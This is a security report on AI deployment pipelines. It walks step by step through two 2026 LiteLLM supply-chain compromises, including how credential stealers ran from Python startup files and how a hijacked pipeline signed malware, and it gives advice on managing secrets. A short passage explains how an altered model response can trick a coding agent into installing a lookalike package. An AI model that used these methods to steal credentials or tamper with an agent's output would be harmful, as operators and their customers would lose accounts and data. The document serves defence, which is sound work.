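# Securing AI deployment pipelines: dependencies, secrets and access in model-serving systems

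## The parts of a model-serving pipeline and what attackers want from them

A model-serving system is the software and machines that load a trained AI model and answer requests to it. Most organisations assemble most of that software from code, system images and model files that other people publish. A set of automated jobs, called the CI/CD pipeline (for "continuous integration and continuous delivery"), then tests, builds and deploys the result. Securing this process means deciding what may enter it, who or what may change it, and which secrets each part can read. A secret is any value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, token or private key.

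Much of the practice of securing model-serving pipelines comes from ordinary software security. Academic work on AI services has concentrated instead on the behaviour of the model itself. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) coded 120 studies of language models offered as services. Of these, 44.2% dealt with behavioural integrity, roughly whether a model keeps to its operator's policies. Service integrity (whether customers get the model they pay for), availability and cost, and accountability together made up 13.3%. The survey included only representative papers on model behaviour, so the imbalance in the whole literature is, if anything, larger. Much of what an operator needs to know about the delivery chain is instead in tool documentation and reports on actual break-ins.

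### The example firm

A hypothetical firm sells a research assistant to other businesses. It serves one open-weight model, meaning that outsiders can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The model runs on a cluster of machines with graphics processors (GPUs). Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and restarts programs across many machines, manages the cluster. The serving engine, the program that runs the model on the hardware, is vLLM, which is also open source.

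For harder questions the firm pays two outside providers. It reaches both through LiteLLM, which is also open source. LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a proxy that passes requests to several model providers and holds the keys for all of them. The firm rebuilds its software images every day to get security fixes quickly. It publishes a small client library that customers install on their own machines. The assistant can open files in a customer's cloud drive if the customer allows it.

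This arrangement is ordinary. vLLM's *Using Kubernetes* guide and Google Cloud's *Use vLLM on GKE to run inference with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale* both explain the serving half step by step.

### From a developer's laptop to a user's request

The chain starts in the source repository, where the firm keeps its own code and the configuration of its pipeline. The firm trusts everyone who can write to the repository and, in effect, their laptops, which hold access tokens and SSH keys (private keys for logging in to other machines). Because the repository holds the pipeline's configuration, a person who can change the repository can often change what the pipeline does with its secrets, which grant more access than that person's own.

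The firm's code relies on packages. A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number, which an installer downloads from a registry of published software. The main public registry for Python is PyPI. Outside code that a program needs is called a dependency, and a dependency that another dependency brings in is called a transitive dependency. The firm therefore trusts many maintainers whom nobody there has heard of. For example, Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that the researcher who discovered the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had been testing a code editor plugin that pulled in LiteLLM.

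A runner, the machine that executes a pipeline job, combines these inputs. Each day it fetches the source, installs the packages, builds new images, uploads them to the firm's private image registry and deploys them to the cluster. To do this it needs several credentials, usually stored in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Any code that runs in the job may be able to read these credentials, including tools the firm added for security. Trend Micro points out that vulnerability scanners need broad read access to environment variables, configuration files and the runner's memory.

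The runner produces a container image. Docker's *What is an image?* defines this as a standard package of every file, library and setting that a container (an isolated process) needs. An image consists of layers, each a set of changes to files. The firm adds a few layers to an image that the vLLM project publishes, so it trusts whoever can publish that base image. Nobody can alter an existing image, but people usually refer to images by tags such as `latest`, and a publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time. The sample configurations in vLLM's guide mostly use `latest`.

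A hash, a fixed-length value computed from the entire content of a file, removes that ambiguity. With an approved hash function, it is computationally infeasible to find two different files that share a hash, so a firm that has recorded an image's hash can detect any change. The hash does not identify who made the image, but the publisher can add a digital signature using a private key, which anyone can verify with the matching public key. According to the *digital signature* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, signatures protect authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality. A malicious file can still have a correct hash and a valid signature if the attacker tampered with the file before the publisher hashed and signed it.

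Model files are usually delivered separately from the image. The firm's engine downloads them at startup from Hugging Face, a public hub for models, and keeps a copy on a storage volume. If the model's publisher restricts downloads to approved accounts, the engine needs a Hugging Face access token. The setup in the vLLM guide stores this token in a Kubernetes Secret (an object for sensitive values) and passes it to the engine as an environment variable. The firm trusts the publisher, the hub and anyone who can write to the storage volume. If it copies the guide's GPU examples unchanged, it also trusts the code in the model's repository, because those examples start the engine with `--trust-remote-code`, which allows Python code from that repository to run.

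Once the engine is running, it answers requests that carry an API key. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a program accepts from other programs, and an API key is a string the caller sends to identify itself. Anyone who has the key can use it, and keys do leak. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 million websites and found 1,748 exposed credentials for 14 providers. Many of these credentials stayed exposed for months or years.

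According to vLLM's *Security* documentation, the key protects only certain paths on the server, and one of the unprotected paths gives access to the same model. Traffic between machines in a multi-machine deployment is also unencrypted by default, so the firm is relying on its private network to protect that traffic, whether or not anyone there decided to.

Programs inside the cluster also need identities, which Kubernetes calls service accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* page, every pod (a group of one or more containers that run together) gets a service account's credentials unless the operator turns this off. The default account can do very little where role-based permissions are on, and its token has been short-lived since version 1.22. The danger comes from accounts with more permissions than their programs need.

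The gateway sits between the firm's applications and the models they call. An administrator uses a master key to create the other keys. Applications get what LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* documentation calls virtual keys, on which the firm can set a budget, an expiry date and a list of permitted models. The gateway's database stores the two providers' real keys, encrypted with a separate salt key. If the operator never set a salt key, LiteLLM's *Adding LLM Credentials* page notes that they are encrypted with the master key instead, so an attacker who steals the master key and a copy of the database can recover every provider key. LiteLLM does not encrypt its request logs or cached prompts.

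The firm trusts the outside providers beyond the gateway with its customers' prompts. These providers treat any request with a valid key as coming from the firm.

The customer's files involve one more kind of secret, the OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorize an application to act for them at another service without giving it their password. The service issues the application a token, normally limited to certain actions, which the application presents with each request. The firm's assistant holds a token for every customer who has connected a cloud drive.

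### The firm's secrets

The table lists the secrets that this arrangement creates. It probably understates the exposure in most real deployments, where copies also turn up in chat messages and on old laptops and forgotten test servers.

| Secret | Who or what holds it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Repository tokens and SSH keys | Developers' laptops | The firm's source code and pipeline configuration |
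| Package publishing token | Pipeline, on the runner | New releases of the client library |
| Image upload credential | Pipeline, on the runner | The images that the cluster will run |
| Deployment credential | Pipeline, on the runner | Changes to what runs in the cluster |
| Image download credential | Cluster | The private image registry, read-only |
| Hugging Face token | Kubernetes Secret; serving engine's environment | Restricted model files |
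| Serving engine's API key | Engine and gateway | Requests to the firm's own model |
| Two provider API keys | Gateway's database | Paid models on the firm's account |
| Gateway master key | Gateway's environment; two administrators | Creation and control of all virtual keys |
| Gateway salt key | Gateway's environment | Decryption of the stored provider keys |
| Database address and password | Gateway's environment | Keys, logs and spending records |
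| Virtual keys | Each application | Models through the gateway, within set limits |
| Service account tokens | Each pod | Whatever the cluster permits that account |
| Cloud credentials | Cluster machines and administrators | Storage, machines and other cloud services |
| Customers' OAuth tokens | Assistant's database | Files in customers' cloud drives |

The runner and the gateway account for more than half of the rows. The runner has write access to almost everything the firm ships, and the gateway can spend the firm's money and read its customers' messages.

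### What attackers want

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups of potential attackers: external adversaries, insiders, end users who abuse legitimate access, and supply-chain intermediaries such as model hub operators and library maintainers. The last group matters here even if every maintainer is honest, because an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gains the maintainer's access.

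Provider keys are probably the easiest target to turn into money. A thief can run expensive models on the owner's bill, a practice known as LLMjacking, or resell the access. GPU time is valuable for similar reasons. An attacker who can reach the engine can query the model for free, and one who can run code on the GPU machines can use them for any computation.

User data takes more work to exploit, but attackers can do more damage with it. Zhou and colleagues count prompts, uploaded files, conversation histories and outputs among the assets of an AI service, and note that they often contain personal or regulated information. In the example firm, this material passes through the gateway and remains in its logs. An attacker with the customers' OAuth tokens could also reach documents that nobody sent to the assistant.

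Model weights may be the most valuable asset of a company that trained its own model. The example firm serves a model that others can download, so stealing the weights would gain an attacker little unless the firm had fine-tuned the model on private data. Tampering is a more serious worry, because an attacker who can replace the weights can change how the model answers.

The power to publish is different because it lets an attacker harm people outside the firm. An attacker with the firm's publishing token can release a poisoned version of the client library, which customers will install on machines that hold their own secrets. A small firm with little worth stealing can therefore still be a useful target. Trend Micro describes a worm, part of the campaign that also hit LiteLLM, that took publishing tokens for npm, the JavaScript registry, from runners. It looked up which packages each token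 could publish and released malicious versions of them, infecting 28 packages from one publisher in under 60 seconds.

### How AI serving differs from an ordinary web service

Most of the chain above, including the dependencies, build servers and API keys, would be familiar to anyone who runs a web shop, but the gateway would not. It exists to pool credentials. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a single endpoint hides many providers' keys behind one gateway key. This improves security because applications don't each need their own copies of the provider keys, and it gives the firm a single place to limit spending. But one compromised machine then exposes everything the gateway handles. Encryption between the application and the gateway doesn't prevent this, because it normally ends at the gateway, where the operator can see prompts, tool calls, credentials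 and responses, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026).

That paper also cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers, which are gateways that third parties run for others to use. Researchers found malicious code in returned tool calls, access to decoy credentials they had planted, and one transfer out of a wallet they controlled. A firm that runs its own gateway does not face a dishonest operator, so these findings are weak evidence of how likely an attack on it is, but they do show what an intruder who took control of its gateway could do. Trend Micro did not think the 2026 campaign had singled out AI infrastructure. The attackers were after credentials in general, and a gateway happened to hold a lot of them.

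Some model file formats and loading options allow a model file to run code on the machine that loads it, though an operator may think of the file as just data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists unsafe model code, tampered weights and malicious adapters (small files that modify a model) as weaknesses of the packaging stage, with remote code execution among the possible results.

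Serving hardware is expensive, so operators try to keep it busy by serving many customers from one engine. Requests from different customers then share the same caches, and vLLM's developers say the engine does not isolate customers who share a server process. They advise running a separate instance for each customer where isolation matters, which loses some of the savings from sharing hardware.

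The software also changes fast. The lists of paths that the API key protects differ between vLLM's documentation pages, so a firewall rule written for one release may be wrong for another. Staying on an old release is also risky. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records a critical flaw that let callers use the engine's API without the configured key. It affected releases from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. The example firm's daily rebuild would have picked up that fix within a day, provided the build takes the newest release, but it would pick up a malicious release just as quickly. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage of the lifecycle because they spread automatically, often without review, through channels that the recipient already trusts.

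Finally, many AI applications are now agents, programs in which the model's output triggers actions such as opening a file or running a command. An agent needs access tokens to do this, and text can influence what it does. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that a string which is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that may write to a database. The same is true of a model's response that somebody alters in transit. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that responses to a coding agent may contain file edits, shell commands and changes to dependencies, so an intermediary that rewrites them can change the repository itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes replacing a package name in an install command with a near-identical name that the attacker controls. If one of the firm's developers lets an agent run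 that command, the attacker's code is on a laptop that holds repository tokens and SSH keys.

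## Two compromises of the LiteLLM gateway in 2026, step by step

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the example firm's gateway, twice in 2026, both times to steal credentials from the machines that installed it. In March they stole a publishing token from LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded the packages themselves. LiteLLM then rebuilt the pipeline to prevent a repeat. In October attackers obtained an owner's token for LiteLLM's organisation on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and had the rebuilt official pipeline publish the malware.

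### March: a security scanner leaks the publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that software projects run in their pipelines. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had rotated its credentials (replaced them and disabled the old ones) after an earlier intrusion, but the rotation was incomplete. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used `aqua-bot`, an Aqua account for automated jobs, to release a poisoned version of the scanner, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also poisoned 75 of the 76 version tags of `trivy-action`, a ready-made step for running Trivy in a GitHub pipeline. A project that had chosen an older version by its tag would then have run malicious code without changing anything itself.

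On 23 March the attackers hit Checkmarx, another security company, in much the same way. They used a compromised service account to hijack all 35 version tags of its KICS scanning action, which stayed malicious for about four hours. The date and duration come from Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised*, a vendor's post that is also a guide to migrating away from LiteLLM. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* lists LiteLLM as the next target in the same series of attacks.

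LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without pinning a version, so it used whatever version was current. The poisoned scanner found the pipeline's PyPI publishing token and sent it to the attackers. Accounts differ slightly on where this happened. Future AGI blames the GitHub action, while BoostSecurity reports that the researcher Rami McCarthy connected the theft to LiteLLM's jobs on CircleCI, a separate build service. In either case, the scanner could read a token it did not need.

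With the token, the attackers no longer needed access to LiteLLM's systems. They published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they uploaded directly to PyPI and had not compromised the GitHub repository, so people who installed from source were safe.

Users of the official Docker image were also unaffected, because its build pins the packages it needs to fixed versions and did not take the compromised releases from PyPI. Pinning Trivy in the same way would have kept the poisoned version out of LiteLLM's pipeline.

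### What the March malware collected, and the bug that exposed it

The attackers put the same credential stealer in both releases, but in different files. In 1.82.7, StepSecurity found it in `proxy_server.py`, a gateway file, so it would run when a program loaded that file. In 1.82.8 it was in a `.pth` file. Python reads the `.pth` files in its package folder every time it starts, and executes any line in them that begins with `import`. A machine with 1.82.8 installed would therefore run the malware whenever any Python program started, even one that did not use LiteLLM. The package's own file list included a correct hash for the malicious file, so checking the files against that list would not have detected it.

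The malware worked in three stages, according to Future AGI. It first searched the places where machines commonly keep credentials:

- SSH keys, and access tokens for Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds
- environment variables and `.env` files, which often hold API keys
- Kubernetes and Docker configuration, and database credentials
- command history, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets

If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, the malware then started highly privileged pods on every node it could reach and used them to read the cluster's secrets and service account tokens. Finally, it installed a background service that kept checking an attacker's server for more programs to run. Removing the LiteLLM package would have left that service in place. The malware encrypted what it had collected and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

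Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) attributes the discovery of the compromise to a bug in the malware that launched child processes in an endless loop and crashed the host machine. This mistake is easy to make with a `.pth` file. If malware in the file launches a second Python process, that process reads the same file when it starts and launches a third. Without the bug, the affected machines might have shown no obvious symptoms.

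According to BoostSecurity, researchers had one other lead from which to start working out the next target, a short message about a GitHub repository with more than 35,000 stars. McCarthy identified the target as LiteLLM and published details of the malware within hours.

### How long and how many

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write that the compromised packages were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes, from the first upload until PyPI blocked installation by quarantining them. PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the files by 16:00 UTC. Future AGI gives the quarantine time as about 11:25, which means the first version was available for about 46 minutes and the second for about 33.

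*Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*, from the software supply-chain company Sonatype, gives "at least two hours" instead. Sonatype wrote it on the day of the attack and may not have known when the package was quarantined. The shorter figure is probably right, because it comes with start and end times.

Sonatype also puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at three million downloads a day. At that rate, the package would have about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 250,000 in two hours. These figures cover all versions, including old ones that users had pinned, and one machine may download the package many times, so they indicate the scale of the risk but are a poor measure of the number of victims.

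The largest estimate, published in August, came from Ofonagoro (2026). *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of CI/CD pipelines, though its headline states the exposure as fact. The 2,500 figure counts organisations whose credentials could have leaked, whether or not an attacker used them.

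In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP. Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM announced a new pipeline on 30 March, six days after the attack. The fullest list of its protections is in a Korean-language account of the October incident, Park (2026), *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* ("LiteLLM v1.107.0 supply-chain attack"):

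- LiteLLM moved its release process into a separate repository.
- It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named pipeline and the pipeline no longer stores a long-lived publishing token.
- It made version tags on Docker Hub, a public image registry, impossible to change, and planned the same for GitHub's registry.
- It began signing its container images with a tool called Cosign.

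LiteLLM also set out to add provenance, a signed statement of how a pipeline built a release and from what source, and to reduce the number of sensitive environment variables. It installed Scorecard and Allstar, which check how a project has set up its repositories. The company then hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started paying outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. In August, Dholakia and Jaffer announced in *August Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM had made 79 security fixes and that Oliver Jensen had joined as director of security.

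By October, a release normally needed both an authorised engineer to start it and approval from an account that worked only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office.

### October: from an old key to the owner's account

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang and Jensen, 2026) is LiteLLM's explanation of the second attack, published two days after it happened. It replaces the company's earlier updates, some of which were wrong. Articles from 21 and 22 October, for example, repeat an early theory that the attacker found a GitHub token in the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server. Most of the following account of the intrusion relies on LiteLLM's own investigation.

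The incident began on 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key was committed to a public repository. The key gave access to LiteLLM's deployment of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that write code, rather than to a gateway. Staff noticed quickly and overwrote the commit, which removed the file from the repository's visible history. They also identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

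Overwriting a commit does not delete copies that others may have made, and the old version can remain available to anyone who knows its identifier. LiteLLM's October report links to the commit. The key kept working for another 136 days, during which LiteLLM hired its director of security and announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of a company's controls.

On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. The platform needed a token because its agents had to open pull requests, which are proposed changes for a person to review. A token from a dedicated account with access to a few repositories would have been enough. LiteLLM had instead given the platform the GitHub organisation owner's token from GitHub's command-line program, without reducing its permissions.

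This gave the attacker control over every repository. Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub issues such a token after the user has passed that check. Wang and Jensen add that GitHub does not ask the token's holder to log in again before sensitive actions, although it asks website users to do so.

To gain more identities, the attacker next added temporary branches (parallel versions of the code) with new pipeline instructions, which the pipeline ran with access to its secrets. This gave them similar tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. They deleted the records of the runs minutes later. They also took tokens for several other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to paid AI models.

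The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives times for most of the later steps. The table combines these with times from Wang and Jensen and from Park. Its last entry is worked out from Martin's report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the Agent Platform's master key |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key and takes the owner's GitHub token |
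| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | Temporary branches send out two engineers' tokens |
| 13 October | Someone registers the lookalike domain that later receives stolen data |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the release pipeline |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release runs |
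| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 13:51 | Exposure ends on GitHub's container registry |
| 14:20 | Exposure ends on Docker Hub |
| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen AWS credentials |

### How the official pipeline came to publish malware

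The attacker first tried to make the release repository fetch its source code from elsewhere by proposing a change that looked normal, but could not get the required approvals. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change directly. From that point, the pipeline fetched its source from `Berri-AI/litellm`, which the attacker controlled, instead of `BerriAI/litellm`.

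The release still needed approval, but LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule earlier that week so that it could publish more often and apply bug fixes to older versions. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them, without the device in the office. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

Keeping the old rule might have made the attack easier to notice, but probably would not have stopped it. Wang and Jensen point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule themselves. They believe the attacker preferred separate identities because these were less conspicuous in the audit logs.

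The pipeline then built, signed and published the attacker's code as LiteLLM 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had signed the images. Park notes that the official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub contained no malicious files, so reviewing it before upgrading would not have revealed the attack.

### What the October malware took

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two components that ran every time Python started: a stealer, again launched from a `.pth` file, and a backdoor in `sitecustomize.py`, another file that Python loads automatically. Because `pip`, the standard Python installer, is itself a Python program, users who tried to replace the package with a clean version could set off the malware again. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files first.

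The stealer looked for much the same things as its predecessor but focused more on AI. Park, citing Upwind's analysis, says it targeted credentials for AI tools such as Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, and Hugging Face tokens. The stealer also read the environment variables of every process it could access and requested the cloud credentials assigned to the machine. If it found a database address, it copied the two tables where a LiteLLM gateway stores its model settings and provider keys.

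This last step would have harmed the example firm most. Encryption would not have protected the two provider keys, because the malware would also have collected the salt key from the gateway's environment.

Anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during the exposure without pinning a version was at risk, as was anyone who ran the images tagged `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` or `main-stable`. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected. The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour 43 minutes and the images on Docker Hub for 2 hours 33 minutes. Removing the images took longer because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker account. A firm that rebuilds once a day at a random time would have had about a 7% chance of picking up the package, or 11% for the `latest` image.

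Wiz put the number of PyPI downloads at about 49,000. As Park points out, this count includes copies made by mirrors and pipeline caches. The number of infected machines could be much smaller, but the count also leaves out machines that ran a malicious container image.

Martin, also citing Wiz, reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen logins for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz thought this matched LLMjacking. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. That is weak reassurance so soon after the attack, because a company may need weeks to trace misuse to one package and may never announce it.

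### Why the hardening after March did not prevent October

LiteLLM discussed this question on 30 October in a post called *What we are changing after October 21*. Much of the answer is in the sequence of events in its earlier report.

Most of the new measures protected the route from the pipeline to the public registries. Trusted Publishing removed the kind of token that TeamPCP had stolen in March, but the October attacker did not need one because they controlled the pipeline, which PyPI trusted. Image signing had the same limit. Permanent tags on Docker Hub prevent anyone from replacing an existing version, but this attacker published a new one, and tags such as `latest` have to move with every release.

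The separate release repository did better because its approval rules blocked the attacker's first attempt and forced them to do something more visible. But the owner's account could override those rules, and a copy of the owner's token was stored in an experimental tool protected by a key that LiteLLM already knew it had exposed. The March work had made the pipeline harder to bypass but had not done enough to limit who could rewrite it.

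There was also time to catch the attacker. Eleven days passed between the theft of the owner's token and the malicious release, and about an hour and a half between the first changes to branch protection and the upload. LiteLLM learned of the malicious release almost an hour after Upwind had reported it.

The company immediately locked its public registries, removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside suppliers. LiteLLM replaced its image signing key on 23 October, and in November it switched to a signing method that needs no stored key. This removes another secret that an attacker could steal, though it would not by itself have stopped a pipeline from signing the wrong code.

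Other changes followed in November. LiteLLM changed its release schedule and began a trial of versions with long-term support, which may ease the pressure that led it to relax the approval rule. It opened a private registry that distributes fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before LiteLLM publishes them. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, reviewed the code and proposed fixes. The registry and the review mainly deal with flaws in the gateway's code, and neither attacker needed such flaws.

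The table lists the steps in both compromises. Where LiteLLM has not described a control, "Apparently not" is a judgement based on what the attacker was able to do.

| Attack | Link in the chain | Control that would have broken it | Did LiteLLM have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | TeamPCP can use an Aqua service account | Complete rotation of Aqua's credentials | Outside LiteLLM's control |
| March | LiteLLM's pipeline runs the poisoned Trivy | Pinning Trivy to the hash of a known good version | No |
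| March | The scanner can read the publishing token | A separate publishing job, with the token available only there | Apparently not |
| March | The stolen token works outside the pipeline | Trusted Publishing in place of a stored token | No; added afterwards |
| March | Users install a release that is minutes old | Pinned versions, or a minimum age for new packages | Pinning protected its Docker image; other users had to set their own rules |
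| October | A master key enters a public repository | A scan that blocks commits containing secrets | Apparently not |
| October | The key still works 136 days later | Revocation on the day of the leak | No; staff saw the need but did not do it |
| October | The key alone lets an outsider into the Agent Platform | Access only through a private network or a second login check | Apparently not |
| October | The platform holds the owner's token | A dedicated account that can only propose changes | No |
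| October | Code on a new branch can read engineers' tokens | Secrets available only to reviewed pipeline code | Apparently not |
| October | The owner's token switches off branch protection | Protection that no single account can remove | No |
| October | Two stolen tokens start and approve a release | Approval from a physical device | Yes, until that week; the owner's token could also have removed it |
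| October | The pipeline builds and signs code from a lookalike repository | An independent check of the source before publication | Apparently not |
| October | Malicious images stay on Docker Hub for two and a half hours | Someone on call who can withdraw images at any hour | No |

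## Keeping secrets out of code, images and logs

The malware in both LiteLLM releases searched files and environment variables for secrets. Secrets also leak without malware when somebody commits a key to a public repository, builds it into an image or prints it to a log. To reduce both risks, a firm needs to know which secrets it has, keep them in one place and hand them to programs only at run time. It can then scan its repositories and images for stray copies and block new commits that contain keys.

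### How often AI keys leak

The largest count of leaked secrets comes from GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software and monitors new public commits on GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, out of 28.65 million across all services.

Many of these keys may not have worked. GitGuardian counts keys with a distinctive format without further checks, and tests validity only for detectors that often make mistakes. It also added many detectors for AI services in 2025, so part of the 81% may be keys it would previously have put in a general category. Its totals also changed when it reprocessed its old data with a better filter for false positives. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes GitGuardian's earlier figure of 23.8 million secrets for 2024, while the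 growth rate in the newer report implies about 21.4 million.

Leaked keys that work tend to stay valid. GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% were still valid in January 2026. In a 2025 leak at Elon Musk's company xAI, which Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* lists among notable incidents, an employee committed an API key for the company's private models to GitHub. GitGuardian warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April.

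In 2025, Wiz also studied a narrower group, the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list that had a presence on GitHub. Its *Exposure Report* found that 65% of them had leaked at least one verified secret. The researchers searched places that ordinary scans skip, including deleted forks (copies of a repository under another account), pipeline logs and the personal repositories of staff. One company with a leak had no public repositories. Wiz does not explain how it verified the secrets or how many stayed valid, but almost half of its warnings got no response or never reached the company.

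The best evidence on hosted AI apps comes from *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, using data from September 2024 to December 2025, and found 3,418 different tokens written into the code or images of 4,846 apps. The token count comes from a scanner, and the researchers do not say how many of the tokens worked.

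Demir and colleagues tested the keys they found on websites. They used each one to send the provider a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belonged to, and counted only those the provider accepted. Of 1,037 candidate OpenAI keys in data from September 2025, 181 passed. The researchers then warned the owners. Within two weeks, half of the exposed credentials had disappeared from the websites, but owners had revoked only about 26%, so the rest still worked for anyone who had copied them.

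### List every secret and its owner

The example firm can start from its table of 15 kinds of secret. For each individual secret, it should add a named owner, its permissions, every program and person that uses it, and instructions for revoking it. The entry for a provider key might list the head of infrastructure as its owner, permission to call two models up to a monthly spending limit, and the gateway as its only user.

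Finding every user of a secret is the hard part, because people copy them. GitGuardian analysed data that a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines, most of them pipeline runners. On average, each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build output and editor configuration. The firm should therefore search its machines as well as ask their users.

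An organization should also search its chat and ticketing systems for secrets. In 2025, 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded for its customers came entirely from tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian rated 57% of these incidents as critical, compared with 44% of leaks in code, possibly because people paste production credentials into a chat when something urgent has broken.

### Move the secrets into a secrets manager

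A secrets manager is a service that stores encrypted secrets, releases each one only to authorized identities, and records every access. HashiCorp Vault and AWS Secrets Manager are widely used examples. For each secret, the firm creates an entry, allows only the listed programs to read it, and changes those programs to fetch it from the secrets manager. The firm then replaces the secret with a new value, because the old copies would otherwise still work, and deletes those copies.

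A program has to prove its identity before the secrets manager releases a secret. If it uses a password stored in a configuration file, that password is another secret the firm has to protect, so an identity issued by the platform is better where one is available.

Storing secrets in one place also makes that place worth attacking. Around the start of June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets belonging to Spaces, the demo apps it hosts for users, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that the disclosure does not show that the intruder took or used every secret. Users could not tell which secrets had been taken, so they had to treat all of them as exposed. If the example firm hosts a demo on such a platform, it should give the demo its own key with a low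 spending limit.

### Deliver secrets at run time

The table compares the main ways to get a secret to the serving engine or gateway. A Kubernetes Secret only stores the value, so the cluster still has to pass it to the program as an environment variable or a file.

| Method | Who can read the value | Where copies appear |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The program, usually any process it starts, and other processes running as the same user or as administrator | Debug output and crash reports |
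| Mounted file | Any process that the file's permissions allow | Backups or images, if somebody copies the file |
| Call to a secrets manager | The program, and anyone who can use its identity | The program's memory, and any log that records the manager's reply |
| Kubernetes Secret | Anyone who may read Secrets or start pods in that part of the cluster | The cluster's database and its backups, unencrypted unless the operator turns encryption on |

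Environment variables are popular because nearly all software accepts them, but they are easy to steal in bulk, as happened in the October attack. A mounted file is somewhat safer because child processes do not automatically receive its contents and the cluster can keep it in memory rather than on disk. A call to the secrets manager leaves the fewest copies and records who requested the secret, but the program cannot start if the manager is down.

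These methods limit how many programs and people can read a secret, but none of them protects it from malicious code inside the program that uses it. A firm that uses Kubernetes Secrets should pay particular attention to who can start pods, because a person with that permission can start one that mounts the Secret and prints it.

Developers should avoid passing secrets as command-line arguments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that other processes on the machine can read a program's arguments, and that agent software may log them.

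### Notebooks, configuration files and agent tools

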